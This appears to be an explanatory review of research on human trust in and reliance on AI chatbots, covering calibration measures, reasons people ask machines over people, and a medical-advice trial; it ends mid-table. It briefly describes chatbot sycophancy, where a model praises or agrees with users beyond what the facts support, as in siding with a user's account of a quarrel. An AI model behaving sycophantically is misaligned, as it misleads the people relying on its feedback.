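# How people ask AI systems for information and feedback, and how they decide what to trust

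## What trust, reliance and calibration mean, and how they are measured

People ask artificial intelligence (AI) systems for facts, explanations, advice and feedback on their work, often by typing a question to a chatbot. These chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that have learned to produce text by training on a vast body of existing text. Their answers are often right but sometimes wrong, and a fluent wrong answer can look exactly like a right one, so people have to decide how much of an answer to believe. Psychologists and engineers had studied similar decisions for decades before chatbots existed, among people who worked with autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers. Much of the vocabulary that researchers now apply to chatbots comes from that work.

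Trust is a person's expectation that a chatbot will help them reach their goal when they cannot be sure it will. Reliance is what they do with its output, whether they adopt it, adjust towards it or ignore it. Suppose someone who takes a daily tablet for blood pressure has a headache and asks a chatbot whether they can safely take a certain painkiller as well. The chatbot answers yes. They may believe the answer but still ring a pharmacist, because a mistake could be serious and the call is free. In that case their trust is high and their reliance is low. They may instead doubt the answer but take the painkiller anyway, because it is two in the morning and the pharmacy is shut, which shows low trust and high reliance.

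### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an action

The definition of trust used here comes from *Trust in automation*, by the engineers Lee and See (2004), and researchers on AI advice still use it. Lee and See place trust in the middle of a chain taken from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention to use it, and the intention leads to action if circumstances permit. Circumstances often prevent the action. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect the action. A researcher who treats the action as a direct measure of trust will attribute all these influences to trust.

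Trust and reliance can also differ when people decide whether to take advice rather than whether to use a machine. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, cites earlier findings that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system that gave it.

The person with the headache could instead have told the chatbot that they had already decided to take the painkiller at bedtime, and asked whether that was sensible. This would be feedback-seeking, which means deliberately trying to find out how good one's own work, conduct or judgement is. The idea comes from the organisational researchers Ashford and Cummings, who argued in *Feedback as an Individual Resource* (1983) that employees actively seek feedback rather than just waiting for managers to assess them. They do this either by asking outright or by watching how other people behave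 and drawing conclusions. Someone who asks a chatbot to judge an essay or a plan is asking outright.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or praise the user more than the facts or the work deserve. The risk is greater when people ask for feedback than when they ask a plain factual question, because they have shown which answer they hope for. Expressed confidence is the certainty conveyed by an answer's tone or explicit wording, whether or not the answer is correct. It is distinct from sycophancy, since a hesitant answer can also be sycophantic.

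The person may later learn whether the answer was correct, which researchers call outcome feedback. If they asked about combining medicines, they may never find out. An uneventful night after taking the medicines together is weak evidence that the combination is safe, because a risky combination may not cause noticeable harm every time.

### Misuse, disuse and calibration

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) defines four terms for how people deal with automation. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it, often because of false alarms. Designers often overlook how rare the dangerous condition is. If it arises once in a thousand cases, an alarm that sounds wrongly in only 1% of safe cases will still produce about ten false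 alarms for each real one, and operators soon learn to ignore it. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without regard for how this affects the performance of the people who remain in it.

Lee and See give examples of both failures by users. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

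For a single piece of advice, overreliance means following wrong output and underreliance means rejecting correct output, whatever the reason. One possible cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and neglect evidence against it. Algorithm aversion means giving a machine's advice less weight than the same advice from a person, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more. Someone can therefore show algorithm aversion and still overrely on a machine, if they would have overrelied on a person even more.

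Lee and See argue that trust should match a machine's true capability, and they distinguish several ways it can fail to. Calibration is the overall match between trust and capability. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Resolution is how finely trust varies with capability; it is poor when a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity has two forms. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each function of a system according to how well that function works. With high temporal specificity, trust follows moment-to-moment changes in the system's capability, not just its long-run average.

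Trust calibration, in the full sense, is how closely a person's trust matches a system's actual reliability, both overall and from one answer to the next. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 95% of questions about common drug pairs and 65% of questions about rare ones, and a user asks about each equally often. A user who expects it to be right 80% of the time on every question is correct about the average, but will double-check common pairs more than they need to and rare pairs less than they need to. Matching trust to reliability from one answer to the next is difficult with chatbots. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe that a system that will take on any task can seem competent at all of them, which hides its weak areas.

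Trust also varies for reasons unrelated to the machine. Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 experiments published between 2002 and 2013 and grouped the sources of variation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general readiness to trust automation, which may differ with age or culture. Situational trust depends on the circumstances; Pearson and colleagues (2016), for instance, tested whether workload and perceived risk affect trust. Learned trust comes from experience with the system. The headache sufferer's trust at two in the morning combines all three, and a single question such as "how much do you trust this chatbot?" will not separate them.

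### How far an answer moves someone

To measure how advice changes a person's answer, experimenters need to know what the person would have said without it. They usually ask people for a first answer, show them the advice, and then ask for a final answer. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor system. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately, and 20 of them used a procedure like this.

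Where the answers are numbers, the standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that their final estimate moves:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a walk will take 40 minutes, hears 60 from a chatbot and settles on 50, the weight they gave the advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it. It is above 1 if they overshoot the advice, below 0 if they move away from it, and undefined if the advice equals their first guess.

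A mean weight of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone moved halfway towards the advice, or from one in which half the people adopted it fully and the rest ignored it. The formula also doesn't account for the true answer. If the walk takes 40 minutes, the person who moved to 50 made their estimate worse, but their weight of advice is still 0.5.

When answers are yes or no, researchers can't measure how far a person moved toward the advice, so they count cases. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the advice, and the switch fraction is the share of decisions that people change after seeing it. Eight of the 22 experiments in the review used the agreement fraction, and eight used the switch fraction. The agreement fraction overstates influence because it includes cases where the person would have given the same answer anyway. The switch fraction mostly avoids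 this problem, but neither measure distinguishes a switch to a right answer from a switch to a wrong one.

### Appropriate reliance

People rely on a system appropriately when they follow it in cases where it is right and they would be wrong alone, and keep their own answer when it is wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) measure this with two numbers in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*.

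They begin from a simple enumeration. The first answer can be right or wrong, and so can the advice and the final answer, which makes eight combinations. In four of them the person and the AI agree from the start. Schemmer and colleagues leave these out. If all three answers are the same, nobody can observe whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves, and if the person abandons an answer that the AI has just confirmed, reliance is hardly the word for it. The other four combinations begin with a disagreement. A person who was wrong can switch to the AI's right answer or fail to (underreliance). A person who was right can hold on to their answer or give it up for the AI's wrong one (overreliance). The two measures follow:

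Relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched to correct advice / cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

Relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept a correct answer / cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and someone who used advice perfectly would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues expect nobody to achieve this in practice, because some of a system's errors are random and people have no way to recognise them.

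Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten take this approach. Another ten use an older one, which counts every final answer that matches wrong advice as overreliance, even if the person had the same answer before seeing the advice. The remaining two look at dominance, which is whether the AI's influence on people helps or harms them.

### One hundred questions

An example shows what each measure captures. A person answers 100 yes-or-no questions, sees an AI's answer to each, and then gives a final answer. The person's first answer and the AI's answer are both right on 50 questions. Only the AI is right on 30, only the person is right on 10, and both are wrong on the last 10. The person alone therefore scores 60, and the AI scores 80. Assume that the person never changes an answer the AI agrees with, so the person can change answers only on the 40 questions where the two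 disagree.

| What the person does | Correct where only the AI was right (30) | Correct where only the person was right (10) | Total correct | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 0 | 10 | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| Always follows the AI | 30 | 0 | 80 | 100% | 0% |
| Follows selectively | 24 | 6 | 80 | 80% | 60% |
| Discriminates perfectly | 30 | 10 | 90 | 100% | 100% |

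The two people in the middle rows are equally accurate but relied on the AI differently. One accepted every answer the AI gave, while the other overruled it 12 times, rightly in six cases and wrongly in six.

The difference would show if the AI got worse. Suppose it starts to fail on 20 of the questions that it and the person both used to get right. Both are now right on 30 questions, and only the person is right on another 30. The user who always follows the AI drops from 80 correct answers to 60. The selective user, with the same habits as before, gets 30 + 24 + 18 = 72. An employer or regulator who had only the original accuracy figures could not have foreseen this gap.

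Schemmer and colleagues also propose counting reliance as appropriate only if the person with advice does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Neither of the two people who score 80 meets this standard, because the AI scores 80 by itself.

The example also shows that two experiments can report very different levels of overreliance for the same behavior if they use different denominators. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (2024), a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, uses the terms that Schemmer and colleagues introduced, but measures them as the percentage of all correct outputs that a user accepts and the percentage of all incorrect outputs that a user rejects. By these measures, the selective user accepts 74 of 80 correct answers, or 92.5%, compared with a relative AI reliance of 80% by Schemmer and colleagues' measure. The same user rejects only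 6 of 20 wrong answers, or 30%, compared with a relative self-reliance of 60%. Ten of the 14 wrong answers counted as accepted were answers the user had already given before seeing the AI's.

Accuracy can also hide differences in reliance in real data. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from an older type of text classifier. The classifier was right on 86% of reviews in general, but the researchers picked the 16 reviews in the test so that it was right on exactly half. Some participants saw only its verdict, and others also saw which words had influenced it. Final accuracy was 53.9% in the first group and 56.3% in the second, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% in the first group and 38.9% in the second (p = 0.05, at the conventional threshold), while relative self-reliance was similar,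 at 71.9% and 69.5%. The participants' main failing was underreliance, which the accuracy figures alone would not have revealed.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only listed features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The intervals around both effects were very wide, roughly 0 to 33% for the rise and 1 to 25% for the fall, so the directions are better established than the sizes. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer were better at keeping their own correct answers but worse at accepting the AI's correct ones. Such changes can cancel out in an average over all questions.

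### The overall rate and the choice of cases

People can follow an AI too often or too seldom, and they can also follow it on the wrong occasions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance does not separate these two problems, which leads to contradictions. When a person with AI advice does worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have followed it too seldom. But when researchers examine such experiments case by case, they often find that most of the lost points come from wrong advice that people accepted, which suggests that people should have followed the AI less.

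Their remedy begins with the reliance level, the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. In the example there are 40 disagreements. The selective user followed correct advice 24 times and wrong advice 4 times, for a reliance level of 28 out of 40, or 70%. The ideal is 30 out of 40, or 75%. This user's reliance level is therefore close to the ideal, but they still finish ten points below the best possible score.

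To explain the ten-point loss, Guo and colleagues calculate what an ideally discerning person would score if they followed the AI exactly as often as the real person did. The ideal person would follow the AI on 28 of the 30 questions where only the AI was right, and keep their own answer on the other two and on the ten where only they were right. That gives 50 + 28 + 10 = 88. The two points between 90 and 88 are the loss from following at the wrong rate (reliance loss), and the eight points between 88 and 80 are the loss from following on the wrong occasions (discrimination loss). For the person who always follows the AI, all ten points are reliance loss, because nobody who accepts every piece of advice could score more than 80.

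Guo and colleagues then divide each loss by the most that combining the person and the AI could add. This maximum is the best possible score minus the score of whichever does better alone, here 90 − 80 = 10, so the selective user's losses become 0.2 and 0.8. Dividing lets researchers compare experiments with different tasks and payments.

Someone with an ideal rate but no discernment would follow the AI in a random 75% of disagreements. On average they would gain 22.5 of the 30 and keep 2.5 of the 10, for a total of 75, which is worse than following every time. The selective user does have some skill, since following at random at their rate of 70% would yield only 74. But that skill is just enough to make up for the good advice they turn down, so they also total 75.

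Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission test questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations didn't help because they made people overrely on the AI. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have addressed the smaller problem. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfect combination of the two would barely have beaten the AI alone. The experiment could therefore hardly have shown whether people complement an AI.

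In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points under one form of advice and by 3.8 under another, but people did not become measurably better at telling right advice from wrong. Explanations had about the same effect on how often people followed advice whether it was right or wrong, and participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. When advice is right more often than wrong, following all advice more often raises appropriate reliance even if people are no better at judging it.

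The example may be wrong to assume that a person can score 90. That score requires something in the questions, the answers or the person's own knowledge that distinguishes the ten disagreements in which the person is right and the AI is wrong. Otherwise, the best policy is to follow the more accurate party every time, which scores 80. Guo and colleagues face this problem with real data, where almost every case is unique and one cannot tell how much an ideal reasoner could have inferred from it. Their main estimates treat the correct choice as fully knowable and therefore give an upper bound. They then repeat the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a lower bound, and report that their conclusions hold.

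### Why questionnaires cannot replace behaviour

Many experimenters ask people how far they trust a system, which is much easier than having them answer every question twice. In the hotel-review experiment, participants rated the AI afterwards on four statements such as "I think I can trust the AI." Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them. But adoption of correct advice was nine percentage points higher with explanations, an effect the questionnaire alone would not have shown.

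Trust and reliance are related. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared what participants said about their reliance on an AI with how often they followed its recommendations, and found a correlation of 0.425. The questionnaire therefore accounts for about 18% of the variation in behaviour (0.425 squared). People who give higher ratings tend to follow more recommendations, but the rating is a poor guide to what any one person will do. It is a worse guide to whether they will be right to follow a recommendation, because the measure of behaviour counts good and bad recommendations alike.

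In a study reported by Lee and See, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) gave people a questionnaire meant to measure complacency about automation, then had them monitor an automated system for failures. When the system's reliability stayed constant, those who scored high on complacency caught 53.4% of the failures and the others caught 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect. Lee and See suggest, only as a possibility for further study, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do. This is one experiment, but it is a good reason not to read a high score on a trust scale as a sign of misuse.

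Satisfaction is also a poor measure of whether people rely on AI appropriately. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites an experiment in which people preferred searching with a language model to ordinary search, even when they made less accurate decisions with it. The paper recommends separately measuring whether a person is sceptical of an answer, whether they check it, and whether it affects their decision. A person can be sceptical without checking, or check and miss the error. Nearly all of the 18 studies in the paper's table measured reliance, but it lists only two as examining scepticism, so researchers infer much of what they say about users' doubts from final decisions.

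Behaviour is also an imperfect measure of trust. Someone who takes a painkiller on a chatbot's advice despite having doubts looks, to an observer, just like someone who believes the chatbot completely. This problem is especially serious in records of real conversations, as Biswas and Lin (2026) acknowledge in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* about their own collection of nearly half a million exchanges. Such records show what users typed next, but not what they privately believed or did afterwards, so someone who leaves the chat to ring a pharmacist may look like someone who accepted the answer.

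### Where the measures strain

All the counts above are based on outcomes, which can seem unfair to a sensible person with bad luck. Passi and colleagues discuss an example from Fok and Weld in which a person has historically been right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI in the one instance where it is wrong, outcome grading classes the decision as inappropriate. Fok and Weld prefer to grade the strategy, so that reliance is appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person on that kind of task. By their standard, a person who always followed the AI may have acted quite reasonably, provided they had no way to spot its errors. Strategy grading also has a drawback, since somebody must establish what the person could have expected, and there may be no track record to consult for a chatbot that answers questions on everything.

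Ibrahim and colleagues discuss at length a further difficulty in applying the formulas to chatbots. The formulas require one question, one piece of advice and one answer that is either right or wrong. In a real conversation a person asks, objects, rephrases and asks again, and by the end it may be impossible to say which ideas were theirs. An answer of several paragraphs can also be right about one thing and wrong about another. The person with the headache might accept both a correct warning about alcohol and an incorrect dose, which would not fit in any single cell of the table. For advice about a career or a relationship, there may be no correct answer to compare with.

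Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance instead by whether the person achieved what they wanted. Overreliance would then mean relying on the model and failing, and underreliance would mean failing without the model when its help would have brought success. This approach can accommodate open-ended tasks, but it allows luck to affect the result again. For example, someone who takes a dangerous combination of medicines on the model's advice and happens to come to no harm would count as having relied appropriately.

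Most measurements so far come from simpler settings. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online crowd workers, and about half of the papers listed as a limitation that the tasks had little to do with what the participants knew or cared about. Seven of the experiments used a simulated AI whose advice the researchers had scripted. Scripting lets researchers control exactly when the advice is wrong, which the two reliance ratios require, but people who have used a particular chatbot daily for months may treat its answers quite differently.

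## Why people ask a machine instead of a person

Most of the experiments described so far showed people an AI's answer, but in daily life people have to decide to ask, and often they could ask a person instead. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February, found that about half said they used chatbots. Good Morning America reported the share as 49%, up from 33% in 2024, although Pew changed the question in between, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Searching for information was the most common use, at 42% of all adults in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). One in five used chatbots for medical advice and one in ten for emotional support or advice. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, so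 many people get answers from AI without choosing to ask it.

OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard analysed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Information-seeking rose from 14% of conversations in July 2024 to 24% in July 2025, Tech Digest reported. *What ChatGPT Users Want* puts practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, at 28.3% of the whole sample and information-seeking at 21.3%. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* (2026) shows that practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the leading uses in the second quarter of 2026. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when the study of 1.5 million conversations came out. OpenAI announced more than a billion in August 2026, according to Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a guide for marketers.

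### What it costs to ask a person

Ashford and Cummings explained that people decide whether to seek feedback by weighing its value against the drawbacks of asking. The value is mainly information. A new employee who asks how a presentation went may learn what to do differently next time. The drawbacks are that asking takes effort, shows other people that the employee is unsure, and may lead to an answer the employee misreads. In *Reflections on the looking glass*, Ashford, Blatt and VandeWalle later sorted two decades of research by motive, including reaching a goal, protecting one's image and protecting one's ego. An employee who suspects the presentation went badly may prefer not to hear it, to protect their ego.

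Anseel, Beatty and colleagues (2015), in *How are we doing after 30 years?*, combined 69 studies of feedback-seeking at work to test this account. Employees who valued feedback more sought it more (a correlation of 0.44), and those who saw greater drawbacks to seeking it sought it a little less (−0.17). The correlation with drawbacks was −0.25 for asking outright and −0.01 for quietly watching how others behaved. Watching also takes effort, but nobody notices it, so people seem to be deterred mostly by the social drawbacks.

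Anseel and colleagues also found only a weak relationship between how credible employees thought feedback was and how often they sought it (a correlation of 0.12, from five studies with 613 people). The correlation varied so much between studies that it may be zero in some workplaces. These correlations come from offices rather than chats with an AI, but they make it less surprising that people would consult a source they have doubts about.

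Experiments give firmer evidence that people ask less when others can see them ask. In *Conveying More (or Less) Than We Realize*, Ashford and Northcraft (1992) had 67 students play a manager answering ten office memos on a computer. After each memo, the student could ask it for comments on the possible replies. Students working in private asked 6.5 times on average. The average was 4.8 when two observers were in the room, supposedly for technical reasons, and 3.8 when observers were supposedly judging what kind of person the student was. The observers could see on a large screen that a student had asked, but could not see the comments.

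The feedback came from a computer in all three conditions, so the students were reacting to the audience, not the source. A chatbot removes this reluctance only if nobody is watching. An employee sharing a screen with a manager may be as reluctant to ask ChatGPT whether an email sounds rude as to ask a colleague.

The students' fear may also have been exaggerated. In a second study, Ashford and Northcraft sent short scenarios to staff with supervisory duties at a college, and 312 replied. When the scenario described a worker with a superior record, asking for feedback improved respondents' impression of them. People who do good work may therefore needlessly avoid asking for feedback.

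*Person- versus computer-mediated feedback* (Kluger and Adler, 1993) compared feedback from a person with feedback from a computer. Participants received no feedback, feedback only on request, or automatic feedback, and each arrangement used either a person or a computer. People were more likely to request feedback from the computer. Feedback from a person also made them perform worse than people who had someone present but received no feedback. Feedback from either source left people less motivated than no feedback. The preference for asking a computer existed when computers could not hold a conversation, which suggests that it does not depend on a chatbot's friendly manner.

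### What a chatbot changes

Researchers who study feedback-seeking were slow to consider machines as a source. For almost forty years they concentrated on supervisors and coworkers, as Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Driving Mechanisms and Impact Effects of Artificial Intelligence Feedback-Seeking Behavior*. Much of what is known about the reasons people give for asking a chatbot comes from small interview studies.

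Most obviously, asking a machine takes less effort than asking a person. For *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) asked 24 people who regularly used AI for emotional support to keep a diary for two weeks, then interviewed them. All 24 mentioned convenience. They liked getting an immediate reply, even when friends were asleep or busy, and being able to give a lot of detail. Most also worried less about privacy and what the listener would think than they did with people. The study included only people who already used AI this way at least once a week, so it can help explain why AI appeals to them but not how common that appeal is.

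Some people ask AI for help because asking a person makes them feel indebted or tries that person's patience. In *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI how to handle a difficult conversation or relationship. One man said that when he asks people for help "I feel embarrassed, like I owe them a favor", and that he has no such feeling with AI. Another had noticed friends becoming impatient when he repeated himself. Each follow-up question to a friend adds to the imposition, which isn't a concern with a chatbot.

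The evidence for embarrassment is better, because Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang varied it experimentally. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes three experiments. In one, 965 people imagined having a problem such as heavy credit card debt. Some read that the cause was unavoidable medical bills, and others that it was frivolous spending. Most people chose to explain the problem to a human adviser when the cause was innocent, but not when it was embarrassing. In another, people wrote about an embarrassing problem of their own. Of those writing to a human, 33% tried to justify themselves, compared with 15% of those writing to an AI.

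These participants generally rated human advisers as more competent than AI. Even when the researchers described the two as equally competent, most participants preferred the human and would pay more for one. People choose the AI when their fear of judgement outweighs the human's advantage, or when they believe the AI is better. However, the choices between advisers were hypothetical, so participants risked nothing by choosing an AI to help with an imaginary debt.

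The risk of being let down can also put people off relying on a human adviser. *Till Tech Do Us Part* examines betrayal aversion, an extra reluctance to take a risk when the harm would come from another person's breach of trust. In its experiment, betrayal aversion made people less willing to delegate to a human financial expert, and they earned 20% less as a result. They showed no such aversion to an algorithm, even though an algorithm can also lose money.

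The fourth reason to avoid asking a person, the risk of hearing something unpleasant, is harder to assess. Many users find AI gentler than people, as the student survey below shows. But some of Wan and Hwang's interviewees went to AI because their friends were too gentle. One woman said her female friends almost always took her side against the man, and she wanted an outsider's view. A chatbot has no loyalty to her, but it has only her account of the quarrel, and a sycophantic one will agree with her much as her friends do. These users reported that the advice seemed neutral, but the study didn't test whether it was.

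Evidence on how people take criticism from a machine is mixed. Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which negative feedback from AI improved performance, apparently because people lost less face and dwelt less on the relationship. They also cite a 2022 study in which people considered negative feedback less fair when it came from a computer than when it came from a human.

Asking a chatbot also has drawbacks. Roughly seven in ten adults in the Pew survey expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and a majority of those who didn't use chatbots gave privacy as a reason. Someone who confides in a chatbot to avoid one listener may worry about unknown readers at the company that runs it. People also usually have to give a chatbot background that a friend would already know. Several of Wan and Hwang's interviewees turned to AI only after they had run out of other ideas, which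 suggests that people don't always ask the easiest source first.

### Trusted less, used anyway

The largest survey of students' choices between human and AI feedback comes from four Australian universities. Michael Henderson, Margaret Bearman and five colleagues published it in 2025 as *Comparing Generative AI and teacher feedback* in *Assessment & Evaluation in Higher Education*. Of 6,960 students who already used generative AI for their studies, 49.7% had asked it for feedback, according to Student Voice's *Students use Generative AI for feedback, but trust teachers more*. Among the 3,328 who compared the two sources, 90.5% rated teachers' feedback somewhat or very trustworthy, and 60.1% said the same of AI feedback.

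Students rated AI and teacher feedback much more similarly on helpfulness, with more than four in five finding each helpful (Glessmer, 2025, *How and why do students use GenAI feedback?*). Buckingham Shum, who co-authored the survey, and Girdler report in *GenAI vs teachers* (2025) that students found AI feedback quick, plentiful, easy to understand and less negative in tone, and felt that asking for it was less risky. They thought teachers were better at identifying what needed improving. Students who hadn't asked AI for feedback mostly doubted its quality, but many hadn't known they could ask.

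About 40% of the students who compared the sources (some 1,300 people) had used AI feedback but did not rate it as trustworthy. The gap between trust in teachers and trust in AI might be wider among all students, because those who distrusted AI most had more reason not to ask it and so weren't in the comparison. Henderson and colleagues did not test whether either kind of feedback was accurate, and few of the students had used an AI system that drew on their own course materials. The percentages also don't show that students asked AI more often than they asked their teachers.

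In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science, who thought aloud while choosing between human and AI explanations of questions in electrical engineering. Some explanations were wrong, and the labels marking them as human or AI were sometimes missing or swapped. The students said they trusted teaching assistants more but avoided asking them for fear of seeming incompetent or being a bother. They doubted AI's accuracy, especially in mathematics, but used it more. One said that AI could be checked in private without anyone judging, "so I use it way more than I probably should".

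Pal and colleagues conclude that competence drives trust while access and anonymity drive reliance, and that trust and reliance may operate independently. Eight volunteers from one field can suggest this pattern but not show how common it is. The students also described their habits from memory, and nobody recorded how often they asked a teaching assistant. Pal and colleagues use "reliance" partly to mean how often students turn to a source, which is different from what they do with its answers. A student who checks AI's answers in private may consult it constantly but use only some of them.

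People can trust one source less than another and still use it more, because trust is only one part of the decision to ask. Suppose a student thinks a teaching assistant has a 95% chance of being right and a chatbot has a 75% chance. A right answer is worth 10 points to the student. The waiting and embarrassment of asking the teaching assistant subtract 4 points, and asking the chatbot subtracts half a point. If a wrong answer does no harm, asking the teaching assistant is worth 9.5 − 4 = 5.5 points and asking the chatbot is worth 7.5 − 0.5 = 7, so the student has good reason to ask the chatbot despite trusting it less.

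The choice changes if a wrong answer is harmful. Suppose it costs 20 points, perhaps because the student will build a whole project on it. The assistant is then worth 9.5 − 1 − 4 = 4.5 points, and the chatbot only 7.5 − 5 − 0.5 = 2. In general, the chatbot is the better choice as long as

gap in the chance of being right × (value of a right answer + harm of a wrong one) < saving in the cost of asking

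Here the gap is 0.2 and the saving is 3.5 points, so the student should switch to the assistant once a wrong answer does more than 7.5 points of harm. Checking can reverse the choice again. If a one-point check catches every error and so prevents the harm, the chatbot is worth 7.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 6 points even when errors would be very harmful. Easy checking is therefore a good reason to use a source one doesn't fully trust, provided that people do check and that the check works.

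The same inequality shows why making a chatbot seem less trustworthy might do little to reduce its use. A warning changes the student's estimate of the chatbot's accuracy, but it doesn't make going to office hours less embarrassing. Pal and colleagues suggest reducing that embarrassment, for instance by letting students ask staff questions anonymously, or by offering a chatbot that helps them write a question for a teaching assistant. They had not yet tested these ideas.

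### When the human adviser finds out

People often ask both a chatbot and a professional, and the professional may mind. *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* (Setionago, 2026) describes four experiments by Gerri Spassova and Mauricio Palmeira, each with roughly 180 to 300 participants. Participants in the first experiment had experience as advisers. In the other three, members of the public imagined advising clients on travel, money or nutrition. All participants read about a client who had received their advice and then consulted someone or something else.

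Monash University's *Revealed* describes a scenario in which participants took the role of a travel adviser who had spent an hour planning a client's trip to North America, only for the client to book through another agent. Half read that the other agent was human and half that it was an AI. When the same client came back months later, participants were less willing to give up their time if the other agent had been an AI. The adviser lost the booking in both versions, so lost income alone does not explain the difference.

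Across the four experiments, advisers were less motivated to work with clients who had consulted AI than with clients who had consulted another human, and they judged the clients who had consulted AI to be less competent and less warm. Advisers reacted this way even when clients had used AI only for background information. Spassova and Palmeira's explanation is that advisers consider AI far inferior to themselves and feel insulted when a client treats the two as comparable. Spassova doubts that better AI will help, because it would also threaten advisers' jobs and self-worth.

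Asking a machine in private can therefore spare a client one social problem but create another if the adviser hears about it. Spassova advises clients not to mention it for now, especially to an adviser they have only just met. However, all four experiments used imagined clients and measured what participants said they would do. An adviser who has known a client for years may react less strongly, and real advisers have fees and reputations to protect. Staying silent can also be risky if a chatbot has given someone a wrong idea about their pension or medicines, because a professional who doesn't know about it has less chance to correct it.

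## How people put their questions, and what gets lost

People who ask a chatbot for help have to decide what to tell it. The person with the headache might ask about the painkiller and leave out the daily blood pressure tablet, because it seems to have nothing to do with headaches. A pharmacist would probably ask about other medicines. Doctors call this taking a history, and diagnosis depends heavily on it. In a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, doctors reached the accepted diagnosis for 66 of them from the referral letter and the patient's account. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, cite that study and point out that most tests of medical chatbots skip history-taking, because they give the model a case that an expert has already written up.

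### A trial with 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when members of the public supply the facts. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people falling ill in everyday life, with conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario could point to. The scenarios also included irrelevant details about lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to pick out what mattered.

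The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups and asked them to imagine the scenario was happening to them at home. Three groups used a chatbot: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Everyone then chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. An answer counted as correct if at least one of those conditions was on the doctors' list. Each group gave 600 answers.

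The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and searched the participants' conversations for the conditions that the chatbots had mentioned.

| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In the model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
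| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

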